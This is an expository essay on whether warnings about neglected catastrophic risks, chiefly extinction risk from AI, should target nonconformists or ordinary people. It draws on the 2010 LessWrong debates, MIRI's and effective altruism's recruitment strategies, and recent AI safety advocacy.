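# Whom to address about neglected catastrophic risks: people ready to dissent, or typical reasoners

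## The choice between seeking an audience and changing one

A neglected catastrophic risk is a possible very large disaster that a few people take seriously and most others dismiss or have never considered. People who warn of one need help from researchers, donors and officials, so they have to decide whom to address. They can look for people who are already comfortable disagreeing with the mainstream, try to persuade people who conform about as much as most, or first win over some respected figures whose support would make the claim safer for everyone else to entertain. Social psychology and studies of climate communication bear on the choice, but most of the direct evidence concerns the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. People have argued about the right audience for warnings about that risk since at least 2010.

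### The 2010 exchange

In August of that year Jonah S., a graduate student in pure mathematics who posted as multifoliaterose, published *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010) on LessWrong, a discussion site about human rationality. He wanted more able people to think about existential risks, which are risks that threaten to end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He argued that the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was driving such people away. His main example was Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher and the founder of LessWrong.

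Yudkowsky had said that if a meteorite hit him, Michael Vassar, the institute's president, would take over responsibility for seeing the planet through to safety. Listeners could easily take this to mean that Yudkowsky's work mattered more than that of almost anyone alive. Jonah S. wrote that they could not check this claim even if it were true, and that people are quick to suspect anyone who seems to be grasping at status. Once listeners found one of Yudkowsky's claims less credible, they found the rest less credible too, including the claim about existential risk. The damage spread to people who had never heard the remark, because they did not want to be associated with a disreputable subject. Jonah S. concluded that a donation to the institute probably did net harm to the cause, and he urged donors to withhold money until its staff took more care. He also reported that Carl Shulman, a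 visiting fellow there, thought the institute's overall effect on the subject's reputation was positive.

Jonah S. understood from their correspondence that Vassar considered anyone such remarks could put off too irrational to be worth having. Jonah S. disagreed with this view, though he acknowledged that he might have misunderstood it.

In the comments, one reader who had come to the subject through Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, which they admired, wondered whether only people with unusual personalities would listen to strange-sounding claims. Jonah S. guessed so. He wrote that the mathematics students he knew could see that Yudkowsky was no UFO enthusiast but dismissed him anyway, mostly out of conformity. The commenter granted that Yudkowsky might need to work on his public relations, but warned against underestimating how hard conformists are to recruit. Unless the general population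 became much saner, the commenter argued, talk of existential risk would sound weird however anyone put it.

Jonah S. agreed, and called it a matter of degree. He suggested that a person might currently have to be in the top 1% of the population in nonconformity to take an interest, and that better public relations could lower the requirement to the top 5%, though he did not know whether these numbers were right. He was thinking of people unconventional enough to be interested but too conformist to take the matter seriously unless those behind it seemed highly credible. He was partly describing himself, since Yudkowsky's outlandish claims had delayed his serious thinking about the subject.

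This evidence is all anecdotal. Jonah S. was generalising from his acquaintances, and the commenter from a single case. Another participant, who had rarely seen anyone react badly to Yudkowsky, asked for examples, and someone posted several weeks' worth of hostile remarks from academics already concerned with existential risk. One of these academics believed that Yudkowsky had never written a computer program. Yudkowsky replied that he had written his first at five or six, and that his own conduct could hardly be the only cause of reactions based on false information.

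Jonah S. later qualified the post. In *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, published that October, he listed eight mistakes in his campaign, including starting it during the institute's annual conference, when the staff were too busy to answer, and stating startling conclusions before giving his reasons. Long conversations with Shulman had also shown him that he had misunderstood some of the institute's activities. In a note added to the original post on 24 February 2014, he wrote that it rested on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the institute, that his concerns were legitimate but mattered less than he had thought, and that his criticisms did not apply to MIRI as it then was. The post is therefore poor evidence of the institute's failings, but the disagreement over conformists does not depend on them.

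### Selecting, changing and following others

The exchange conflates two activities, selecting an audience and changing one. *Selecting* means directing a message at people already disposed to take it seriously, as a choir does when it advertises for singers in a music shop. *Changing* means altering the beliefs of people who were not so disposed, as a dentist does in convincing a patient who thinks flossing is pointless. The proposal to move from the top 1% to the top 5% fits neither definition neatly. It makes the message and the people delivering it look more credible, so some people who would have ignored the old version are disposed to accept the new one, though none of them has become less of a conformist. The number of people "already inclined" to accept a message therefore depends partly on what it asks them to accept and who delivers it.

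The *typical reasoner*, who falls well outside either percentage, is a person of ordinary conformity who by default accepts the mainstream view of which risks are serious. A homeowner is a typical reasoner about floods if they buy flood insurance because the bank and the neighbours treat the street as liable to flood, and would otherwise never look at a flood map. Intelligent people can be typical reasoners too, if Jonah S. was right about the mathematics students.

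Typical reasoners rely on *social proof*, treating what other people believe or do as evidence of what is true or acceptable. A tourist uses it when choosing a full restaurant over the empty one next door. Psychologists distinguish two pressures to conform. *Informational influence* leads people to follow others who may know something they don't. For example, a driver who sees every car ahead turning round assumes that the road is blocked and turns too. *Normative influence* leads people to follow others to avoid the social consequences of standing out, as when a guest laughs at the host's joke without finding it funny.

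Jonah S.'s account includes both pressures. Some listeners reason that sensible people would be worried if there were anything to worry about, so they are responding to information, of a sort. Others privately suspect that the warning is sound but change the subject because they fear seeming like cranks, so they are responding to a norm. The two responses look the same from outside but call for different remedies. A better argument may persuade the first group but do nothing for the second, who already suspect that the warning is sound.

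### Why a neglected risk is a hard case

A cautious person can check most warnings against some record. Insurers and hospitals, for example, count the people killed each year by house fires and influenza. A warning of human extinction has no such record, and nobody could collect one. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described this difficulty in the comments under GiveWell's blog post *Singularity Summit* (June 2010). He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in the figure. But he distrusted a "story someone told me with no serious empirical grounding", where he had no sense of the probability except that it seemed very low, and the size of the stakes was supposed to compel him anyway. He compared this to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger extracts money by promising or threatening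 something so vast that even a minute chance of it seems to justify paying. It also bothered him that most arguments for working on existential risk sounded as though they would be equally good whatever the facts about the world were.

Nick Beckstead, replying under the same post, argued that a person can be unable to name a probability and still be sure that it exceeds some floor, say one in a million. He added that ignoring the risk is also a choice, and a harmful one if the probability is higher than it seems. Karnofsky answered that he could not comfortably put the Singularity Institute's chance of success above any floor. His answer concerned the proposed remedy, but he took the danger itself seriously. GiveWell's post had stated his belief that AI carried enormous risks and called it a shame that many people laughed off the discussion. A person can accept a warning and still decline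 to fund those who issue it, and this distinction matters when counting how many people a warning has won over.

The complaint about evidence has persisted. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay on the website of their AI company Mechanize, in response to critics who had told them that their work would destroy the world. They wrote that they wanted to engage but could find no standard argument to respond to and no single text that united these critics.

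Someone who cannot test a claim can still ask who believes it, but this also works against a neglected risk, which almost by definition has few believers. In *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* (2010), a LessWrong post that drew more than 500 comments, XiXiDu asked whether readers were supposed "just [to] believe Eliezer Yudkowsky". Jonah S. quoted another passage from the post in *Other Existential Risks* (2010), in which XiXiDu could not judge how likely a runaway superhuman AI was, even compared with the possibility that everyone is living in a simulation, and did not know whether to trust the data behind anyone's estimate. In the debate under *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, a commenter asked whom a well-meaning politician or billionaire should trust when the experts on the technology see no danger and a fringe group says that it alone understands the threat. One participant's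 advice was to "level up first", that is, to learn enough to judge the arguments directly. That is sound advice for someone with time to study, but it is not much use to a legislator, and it implies that the arguments cannot settle the decision until the learning is done. In 2010 a typical reasoner who counted the believers in AI risk would have found very few, though the balance of opinion has since shifted, and by 2023 well-known researchers were putting their reputations behind the warning.

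Earlier alarms also give people reason to doubt new ones. XiXiDu had believed many things that made sense but turned out to be wrong. Many people remember *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 study that modelled the collapse of industrial society, as a failed prophecy, and a new warning of collapse reminds them of it. Even Jonah S., who was open-minded, thought that people who make strange-sounding claims are statistically not worth listening to, and that being too willing to hear them out can waste large portions of a life. If so, the typical reasoner's dismissal is a sensible policy, because it saves a great deal of time and is usually right. But it also rejects the rare sound warning, and the person applying it has no easy way to tell that warning from the many unsound ones.

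### Converts per contact

Some simple arithmetic helps to locate the disagreement. Let a contact be one person who receives the message, and a convert a contact who afterwards takes the risk seriously. Then

converts per contact = *s*·*a* + (1 − *s*)·*b*

where *s* is the share of contacts already inclined to accept the message, *a* is the conversion rate among the inclined, and *b* is the conversion rate among the rest. The first term is the yield from selecting and the second the yield from changing. Vassar's reported position amounts to saying that *b* is not worth pursuing.

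Channels differ in price as well as in audience. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an organisation has $10,000 to spend and converts 20% of the inclined people it reaches. It can hold small seminars for people who already read about unconventional ideas, at $10 per person, and half of those who come will be inclined. Or it can advertise to the general public at 50 cents per person, but only 1% of the people it reaches will be inclined.

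| Channel | Contacts | *s* | Converts if *b* = 0.1% | Converts if *b* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seminars at $10 each | 1,000 | 50% | about 101 | 105 |
| Advertising at $0.50 each | 20,000 | 1% | about 60 | 238 |

If the message converts one in a thousand of the uninclined, the seminars convert far more people than the advertising, despite costing twenty times as much per person. If it converts one in a hundred, the advertising converts more than twice as many as the seminars. The result changes this much because *b* applies to 19,800 of the people who see the advertisement and to only 500 of those at the seminars. The two channels convert equal numbers when *b* is about 0.3%. Nobody in the 2010 debate could have said whether the true figure was above or below that, and distinguishing a rate of three in a thousand from one in a thousand takes a fairly large study.

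In the formula, Jonah S.'s guess amounts to a higher *s*. If better public relations raised the inclined share of the general public from 1% to 5%, with *b* still at 0.1% and the seminars unchanged, the advertising would produce about 219 converts, again more than the seminars. But one commenter objected that a speaker who shapes a message for one audience may lose another that matters more. If Yudkowsky had kept quiet about his stranger ideas, he might not have attracted the people who came because of them. In the formula, wording that raises *s* or *b* may lower *a*.

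His original charge was more serious than a low conversion rate. He thought some listeners came away less willing to consider the risk than before. To include this effect, *b* has to be the share of people won over minus the share put off. If the advertisement converts 0.1% of the uninclined and sets another 0.5% against the subject, *b* is −0.4%, and spending the $10,000 produces a net loss of about 39 people. Another commenter doubted that the people put off should be subtracted, at least for fundraising, because someone who thinks an organisation is crazy gives it no less than someone who has never heard of it. That holds for someone who would have given nothing anyway, but it is less convincing for a future colleague or an official who may one day vote on the matter.

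The formula also counts every convert equally, regardless of ability. Yudkowsky commented under the post that he would rather have a few really good rationalists as allies than a lot of mediocre ones who think the idea is cool and then do nothing about it. The totals in the table are nearly irrelevant if one of the seminar's converts goes on to do research that a hundred of the advertisement's converts could not, or if the advertisement happens to reach the chair of a legislative committee.

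The formula also ignores the effect of one convert on the next. It treats contacts as independent, but a convert who speaks openly gives everyone who hears them a little social proof. Some people will openly accept a view only once a certain share of others, known as their threshold, has done so, and each earlier convert brings them closer to that point. But if the first converts seem odd to everyone else, they may discourage the next person from joining them.

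## The case for seeking people who already dissent

Yudkowsky worked out much of the reasoning for this position before the 2010 argument, in essays that are mostly about conformity and barely mention recruitment. *Lonely Dissent* (2007) starts from Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people were far more willing to contradict a group's wrong answer once someone else had done so. Yudkowsky argued that very few people can be the first to speak up, which means leaving the pack rather than joining a rebellion.

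Yudkowsky compared joining a rebellion to wearing black to school, where teachers and classmates may disapprove but recognise the role. He compared lonely dissent to wearing a clown suit. His adult examples were vegetarianism and cryonics, the practice of freezing people's bodies or heads when they die in the hope that future medicine can revive them. People who disagree with a vegetarian still think they understand the motive. A cryonicist has to explain the idea alone, to listeners who have no ready response and mostly conclude that the speaker is weird. He thought people fear this reaction more than death, because many more go skydiving than sign up for cryonics. This comparison proves little, since someone can turn down cryonics simply because they doubt it will work.

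In 2010, warning about AI was much more like advocating cryonics than vegetarianism, because supporters had to explain the idea alone. If Yudkowsky was right that most people dread doing this, the first supporters of a neglected claim have to come from the few who don't mind. Asking people whether they are among those few isn't much use because, as he complained, everyone wants to be an iconoclast.

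In the same essay, Yudkowsky wrote that he would happily have worn the clown suit, but he considered this a bias he had to correct, because other people do have reasons for what they think. He added that, for a scientist, coming up with a new idea is much easier than coming up with one that is also true. A recruiter who selected only for fearless dissent would therefore recruit many cranks.

### Finding dissenters who are right

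In *The Correct Contrarian Cluster* (2009), Yudkowsky proposed a way to tell dissenters who reason well from those who don't. He guessed, without experimental evidence, that willingness to state unpopular views is a lasting trait. If so, someone who thinks that explosives brought down the World Trade Center is more likely than average to believe in homeopathy too. But two people can hold the same unpopular view for very different reasons. Yudkowsky's example was the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in its own branch of reality. One person believes it after studying enough physics and probability to judge that it is the simplest reading of the theory, while another likes the idea of a world where Jesus is Batman. Only the first person's habits of thought are likely to produce true beliefs on other subjects.

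The proposed test has four steps:

1. Write a long list of contrarian views, including some whose truth is uncertain, and poll ten thousand educated people on them.
2. Choose as anchors a few contested questions whose answers are nevertheless clear. Yudkowsky's were atheism (true), many-worlds (true) and the possibility of philosophical zombies, imaginary beings physically identical to people but without consciousness (false).
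3. Pick out the respondents who got the anchors right.
4. See which other unpopular views these people hold more often than contrarians in general do, and give those views more weight.

If people who passed the test were much more likely than other contrarians to believe in cold fusion, Yudkowsky would take that as a reason to look into it more deeply. He preferred to examine the arguments themselves wherever he could, and he did not propose to believe in cold fusion on those people's word.

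Suppose, for illustration, that a recruiter gives such a test to a group of contrarians. One in ten reasons carefully and gets each anchor right 90% of the time, while the rest are right half the time. Someone who gets all three right then has about a 39% chance of being a careful reasoner, up from 10%. But this calculation treats the three answers as independent. If the questions are so alike that anyone who gets one right gets them all right, the chance is only about 17%. Yudkowsky saw this problem in his own anchors, which were all logical and formal, and which he thought had more in common with one another than with a subject like dietary science. More varied anchors would fix that, but each addition would raise the risk that one of the supposedly clear answers was wrong.

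He knew of no survey of this kind, and commenters raised other problems. One, who could not follow the mathematics of quantum physics, asked why he shouldn't just defer to physicists, many of whom reject many-worlds. Yudkowsky replied that an anchor only had to be true, and that respondents could reach it either by doing the mathematics or by trusting the right physicists. The method therefore depends heavily on whoever chooses the anchors being right, and Yudkowsky's own choices are open to dispute. A commenter on *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong* who had marked undergraduate philosophy thought he had made a subtle error about zombies.

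Another commenter pointed out that a view can be unusual in society but common among the believer's friends. For instance, libertarians are a minority among economists, but perhaps not in the George Mason University department where Robin Hanson worked. Hanson suggested that the poll also record which respondents knew each other.

In *Look for Lone Correct Contrarians*, Gram_Stone (2016) built this concern into the test. Gram_Stone explained in the comments that the beliefs worth looking for are true ones that people generally can't pick up by copying those around them. The less likely someone is to have copied a belief, the better evidence it is of their judgement. Atheism, one of Yudkowsky's anchors, had become too common to qualify. By the same reasoning, concern about AI is good evidence of independent judgement in someone who has never met anyone else who shares it, but not in a regular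 at LessWrong meetups.

Gram_Stone had tried to interest people in LessWrong's ideas, with mixed results, and then found a better method by accident. An Amazon review of a book on unusual gardening methods seemed to come from a kindred spirit, so Gram_Stone read the reviewer's other reviews, which went back more than a decade. The reviewer thought the benefits of nuclear power heavily outweighed its risks, took evolutionary psychology seriously and noticed when people were confusing themselves with labels. Gram_Stone tracked down the reviewer's website and email address, and wrote to say that there was a whole culture of people like them. The reviewer replied within ten minutes. A friend had already persuaded the reviewer to buy *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, a very long collection of Yudkowsky's essays, and the reviewer was enjoying it.

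The story suggests that a stranger's scattered opinions can reveal a receptive person. It does not show that looking for such people gains converts, because the friend had got there first. The method can also miss people. One commenter recalled dismissing Nate Soares, who went on to lead MIRI, as not very interesting when he first came to LessWrong meetups.

### Why a few people might be enough

Seeking out dissenters is worthwhile only if a small number of people can do something useful about the risk. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) distinguished majoritarian strategies, which depend on winning over most of a society, from local ones, which a single well-funded project could carry out. A majoritarian strategy requires building a movement over many years, defeating opposing factions, a good deal of luck, and a public already willing to listen. History books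 make this look easier than it is because they focus on the movements that had an impact. Yudkowsky advised anyone unwilling to devote their whole life to a majoritarian strategy not to bother, and added that one life would not be enough anyway. He thought that raising a hundred million dollars, though hard, would be far easier than achieving global political change.

Yudkowsky defended a version of this view in October 2013 at a meeting with Karnofsky and two others who doubted MIRI's strategy: Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, a biophysics researcher there who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. In the edited transcript (MIRI, 2014), Yudkowsky said the institute was gathering people to do research and was less interested in people who would influence others. He and Karnofsky agreed that such research required cause neutrality,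 a willingness to choose a problem for its importance regardless of one's previous work. They thought most academics lacked this quality, and Yudkowsky said that "you can't just give people cause neutrality."

Karnofsky thought the work could go ahead without it. He expected that if good academics took up AI safety for any reason, they would apply their usual standards, and the silly proposals that discouraged Yudkowsky would stop. He considered the problem too hard for a team Yudkowsky had trained, and wanted a large, decentralised field like string theory. Yudkowsky found this less attractive because he couldn't picture everyone learning to build a safe AI without somebody building an unsafe one five years earlier.

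They also disagreed about how hard it would be to win wider support. According to MIRI's summary of the meeting (2014), which all the participants approved, Karnofsky and Amodei thought it relatively easy to get people to rally usefully behind safety issues, and Yudkowsky thought it hard. In the transcript he ranked dangers from easiest to hardest to understand: asteroids, global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and AI. He put the limit of what politicians could grasp between engineered viruses and nanotechnology. Later events support Karnofsky and Amodei's view, since well-known researchers had taken up the warning by 2023. But that was ten years later, after AI had become far more impressive, so it is weak evidence of what a recruiter could have achieved in 2013.

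A second premise is that complicated ideas stay accurate only when they are communicated in full. Kerry Vaughan of the Centre for Effective Altruism argued this in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (2017). Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for the most effective ways of doing good. One of its early ideas was earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. The full argument covers, among other things, who would otherwise fill the job and which skills the donor would build. Supporters had explained it in a 15-page journal paper and a 100-page master's thesis, but the headlines that followed their interviews included "Join Wall Street. Save the world."

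Vaughan judged a channel by how many ideas it can carry, how deeply people can explore them, how much feedback the listener can give, and whether people are in a frame of mind to reconsider. A heated political argument on Twitter fails on all four, while a long conversation in person does well. He also expected ideas that lose their detail to become more like what most people already think, which would be a particular problem for a neglected risk. "AI could cause human extinction" might well become "AI needs sensible regulation", which is easier to agree with and would require people to do much less.

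The third premise is that time spent on unreceptive people is wasted. On Vaughan's account, it can also be counterproductive. He drew on a model by Owen Cotton-Barratt that tracks how much people know about a set of ideas (awareness) and how favourably they feel towards them (inclination). Raising awareness without inclination can win some supporters quickly but reduce the number who might ever join, because many people first encounter the ideas in an unattractive form. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* therefore recommends increasing both together, and favours personal contact and careful research over the mass media.

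Neither of the first two premises favours dissenters. A small research team needs able people, but plenty of able people are conformists. A weekend conference could explain AI risk accurately to typical reasoners. The case for dissenters also assumes that while a claim is still disreputable, hardly anyone else will come to the conference or stay in the field afterwards. The argument is therefore strongest in the earliest years of a cause and weakens as respectable people join.

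### Recruitment by selection

Long books were among the movement's main recruiting tools. The *Long-Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decision* (2019), from a fund that makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks, recommended $28,000 for giving *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* to winners of the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad. The book is Yudkowsky's fan fiction, more than 600,000 words long, about a Harry Potter who applies the scientific method to magic. The prizewinners had already shown mathematical talent, and only those who really liked this way of thinking would finish such a long book. One critic of the grant asked why prizewinners needed lessons in reasoning, and why they should not get a cheaper book that was actually about effective altruism. A defender replied that summer programmes for mathematically gifted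 students already existed, so readers whom the book inspired would have somewhere to go next.

Other recruiters worked through universities, where student groups ran reading courses lasting several weeks. One 2022 issue of the newsletter *Monthly Overload of EA* advertised a two-to-four-month fellowship for "intellectually curious" students in Nairobi, a training programme for students and people early in their careers, and undergraduate scholarships for students hoping to start at top British and American universities. The scholarships came from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. A scholarship to a famous university appeals to conventional high achievers at least as much as to lonely dissenters. In practice, recruiters selected mostly for youth, ability and curiosity.

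Open Philanthropy's longtermist effective altruism (EA) movement-building team aimed to enlarge the pool of people motivated and well placed to work on projects such as reducing existential risk, according to Claire Zabel's *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (2022). Longtermism is the view that improving the far future should be a leading moral priority. The team put the number of people significantly engaged with EA at only 2,000 to 3,000 as of 2020, and said it should be far larger.

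That July, Zabel wrote a memo for a retreat, questioning whether the movement was selecting for the right things. She published it the following year as *EA and Longtermism: not a crux for saving the world* (2023), describing it as her own hypothesis, not her employer's policy. Recruiters had usually introduced people to effective altruism first, then to arguments about the far future, and only then to existential risk. Each stage required abstract thinking and a willingness to go against ordinary feelings about whom and what to care about. Zabel suspected that this approach was losing people who would have done excellent work on the risks but found the philosophy off-putting. She wanted more recruiters to begin with the risks and tell people that they and their families might die because a small group was being reckless with technology, which someone could accept without holding any unusual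 moral views.

She attributed the older approach partly to a time when existential risks seemed remote and people needed unusual moral views to make them a priority. By 2022 AI had advanced, more credible people were making the case for concern, and COVID-19 had shown how badly respected institutions could handle a disaster. She also thought recruiters used the older approach because they assumed other people's minds were like their own and enjoyed the company of the people it attracted. The strongest counterargument she knew was that few people then working full-time on AI or biological risks had come in through the existential-risk message alone, though this had become less true by 2023. She proposed a moderate shift of effort that would keep the older route open.

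In the memo, Zabel still recommends selecting people who would take the risks seriously once they heard about them. But Zabel drops a filter that had been in place for years, and implies that it selected for a taste for moral philosophy, which a person can lack and still be very useful in preventing a pandemic.

### The people it puts off

A message that suits dissenters may repel everyone else. Yudkowsky described how this could happen in *Contrarian Status Catch-22* (2009). The first people to support a strange but correct idea are those who care least about conformity. They tend to state it bluntly, without the deference that high-status opponents expect, and to hold other strange views. Other people come to associate the idea with arrogance and oddity, so supporting it now means joining a disreputable group as well as believing something unusual. A recorded conversation with the computer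 scientist Scott Aaronson prompted the piece. Aaronson said he was less uncomfortable with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics than with "the air of satisfaction that often comes with it".

Steinhardt saw a similar problem at MIRI. In a January 2014 conversation that MIRI also published in summary, he told Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, that cultural and communication differences might be a bigger obstacle to engaging other researchers than the length of the argument. He would have started with the harm that badly engineered systems already do, then pointed out that people increasingly rely on autonomous systems. Muehlhauser had once drafted a paper along these lines, "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but some people were not excited by the framing.

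One way to find people ready to dissent may be to state the whole claim from the start, including extinction. Someone who hears it and wants to know more has shown some tolerance for lonely dissent, while someone drawn in by a milder version has not and may leave on discovering the rest. Zabel's memo gives this some support. She thought that introducing people to effective altruism first left more of them surprised and disappointed later, and she felt "a bit dicey" about doing so while expecting them to end up somewhere more specific. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the Strategic Ambiguity of 'Doing Good'*, likewise distinguished the movement's public face from its core and discussed its recruitment as a funnel.

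Seeming normal also has drawbacks. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post advised contrarians to seem normal anyway and to present their unpopular idea as an ordinary part of their outlook, and Shulman strongly agreed. Yudkowsky didn't dispute the advice but replied that he couldn't follow it if he tried for a hundred years. Another commenter urged him not to try, since he would have to conform on every other subject and spend years defending the views of high-status people before he had enough prestige to promote his own.

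The case for candour is a good reason to state the conclusion plainly, but not to be unpleasant about it. Saying that AI could kill everyone tests whether listeners can consider the possibility, but saying it smugly also tests whether they can tolerate smugness, which has no obvious connection with research ability. Smugness may also turn listeners against the whole subject, as Jonah S. feared. Aaronson could easily follow the physics and was willing to argue about it in public, but the manner still bothered him. He later spent two years at OpenAI working on AI safety.

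## The case for persuading ordinary people

In 2013 Yudkowsky still wanted MIRI to focus on gathering researchers. By 2024 it had concluded that only a worldwide shutdown of work on the most advanced AI systems could prevent extinction. A small team of exceptional people might conceivably build a safe AI, but it can't shut down other laboratories. Governments can, so MIRI began to address officials and voters.

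### MIRI's new audience

MIRI explained the change in a communications strategy published that year. Its main audience was policymakers and their staff. Because some of them could not check its claims, MIRI also wanted to reach the advisers they consult, particularly people with national security experience who think carefully about risk. It did not expect to convince a large majority of recognised AI experts, and did not think it had to. It wanted to reach the general public because elected officials like to please their constituents.

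The institute still selected some of its audience. It kept talking to very technical people, who had been its most persuasive supporters and the hardest for a charismatic opponent to win back. It also wanted them to test its arguments, which a general audience can't do.

Several people had urged MIRI's communications manager to be more diplomatic and to stay inside the Overton window, the range of positions considered politically acceptable. The manager answered that many organisations were already doing so, often while privately agreeing with MIRI, and that audiences know when someone is manipulating them. Bluntness also suited a request as large as a shutdown, because politicians who only half understood the danger would bargain over it as they do over everything else and reach a compromise that would not work.

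MIRI planned a new website and a short book for general readers. The book became *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares. MIRI left protests and grass-roots organising to others. It also asked supporters to talk to their friends and families about the risk and report what happened, because it found the effect of its own interviews and articles hard to measure.

### Why the public might be needed

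Even laws milder than a shutdown may need public support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Seismic Foundation, the think tank Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State, points out that most people favour regulating AI but few rank it among the most important problems. Elites and lobbyists usually settle issues that the public considers such a low priority. The lobbyists on the other side are well funded. Leading the Future, a network of US political committees backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million, according to *The AI safety movement needs normies* (April 2026), an essay in the AI publication Transformer.

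People concerned about AI have won policies without a mass following. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025) lists President Biden's 2023 executive order, Britain's AI Security Institute and parts of the European Union's AI Act. But President Trump rescinded the order, and the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its act. Policies won without a mass following may be easy to remove, because few voters notice when they are gone.

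PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, reports in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026) that a member of the European Parliament told the group she agreed with it but could not act without public support. Politicians sometimes say this to get rid of campaigners politely, but it's also often true.

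Favourable opinion polls may not be enough either. Kuperman (2026), in *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, notes that majorities of Americans have supported legal marijuana since 2013, and that since 1999 more have favoured ending the Cuba embargo than opposed it. Yet when Kuperman wrote, marijuana was still illegal under federal law and the embargo was still in place. On Kuperman's account, Congress acts reliably only when an issue threatens its members' re-election. That is a reason to organise voters, but it also makes the task much harder, because a campaign could move millions of people from indifference to mild concern without changing what Congress does.

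Typical reasoners may at least be easier to persuade than specialists. Ruthenis (2025), in *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, distinguished persuasion, which changes what people believe, from framing, which changes how much weight they give to beliefs they already hold. Persuasion works best on people who know little about a subject, especially on the first attempt. Ruthenis thought machine-learning researchers, the US officials who mattered and habitual readers of online arguments about AI had made up their minds by February 2025, so further papers and demonstrations would achieve almost nothing. Most other people had barely heard the case. They thought of AI as a chatbot whose makers had written all the code by hand and understood it. Yet they could grasp a threat to many lives, as they did when astronomers gave an asteroid a 3% chance of hitting the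 Earth, and they readily believed that greedy corporations might get everyone killed.

The claim about specialists is too strong. One commenter replied that machine-learning researchers revise their views all the time. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (July 2026) makes nearly the opposite diagnosis of officials, that most don't believe the problem exists because they know so little about it. If so, many people in government still need persuading.

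Ruthenis's theory also implies that a clumsy first message does lasting damage. He worried that many people would first hear of the risk from what looked like a fringe protest and then be harder to persuade. When a defender of PauseAI's protests objected that he had no evidence for this, he conceded that his intuition might be wrong.

The public already has fears to build on. Transformer cites an NBC News poll in which American voters viewed AI less favourably, on balance, than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that people worry most about what they are feeling now, such as the threat to their jobs, but that this "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. A typical reasoner whose neighbours already dislike AI can dislike it too without social risk, but may still face some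 for saying that it could kill everyone.

Persuading ordinary people is also a matter of legitimacy. If AI endangers everyone, a small and mostly male group centred on San Francisco has no obvious right to decide the response on everyone's behalf. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and co-founded a fellowship for people who make videos about AI, asked how such a group could know what people like Singh feel. This argument would hold even if the group could solve the problem alone. Legitimacy also matters in practice, because outsiders who see only fundraising and private meetings can't easily tell sincere concern from a pursuit of power.

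### Telling people the whole argument

Those who want to address the public disagree about what to tell it. Some would begin with extinction, others with harms that people can already see. Soares, in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to the book, gives four reasons for beginning with extinction:

- Leading with job losses or bioterrorism is dishonest if the speaker considers them secondary, and listeners notice when an argument is slightly off.
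- It is probably unnecessary. At one dinner, guests concerned about AI talked about terrorists using it. An elected official replied that he was much more worried about AI improving itself and wiping out humanity, and that this could start within three years.
- The remedies are different. A law against deepfakes, or even a good defence against engineered viruses, would not stop a company from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.
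- There may be no time to lead people up a ladder from familiar worries to the unfamiliar one.

The charge of dishonesty applies to people who hide their motives, but not everyone who starts with near-term harms is hiding one. John Sherman, a former television producer who now runs the AI Risk Network, told Transformer that extinction was his main concern and that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". A parent who campaigns about chatbots because they frighten her isn't hiding her motive either.

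Soares also believes that timid messages have already done harm. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he discusses SB 1047, a California bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it. A friend who had helped draft the bill thought a slightly milder version might have survived. Soares thought that people who really expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual reports, and that politicians had therefore treated regulation as a ploy by big companies to keep out competitors. He acknowledged that the case didn't settle the disagreement, since both of them could fit the events to what they already believed.

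ControlAI, a British non-profit, has better evidence that bluntness can work. Alfour (2026) writes in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that some people advised the group to stick to "current issues". In little more than a year, the group briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign on binding regulation, extinction risks and superintelligence. That is a high rate of success, but lawmakers who accept a briefing are presumably more receptive than those who ignore the email. Adding a name to a campaign is also a much smaller commitment than voting against one's party. The group won this support largely through direct contact, without a mass movement.

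Ordinary people don't attend briefings, so campaigners have begun paying to reach them through creators they already watch. The Future of Life Institute, another AI safety non-profit, planned to spend $100,000 a month on digital media and had funded 30 projects, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (April 2026). That is little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars donors had spent over the previous decade to get elite institutions to take the risk seriously.

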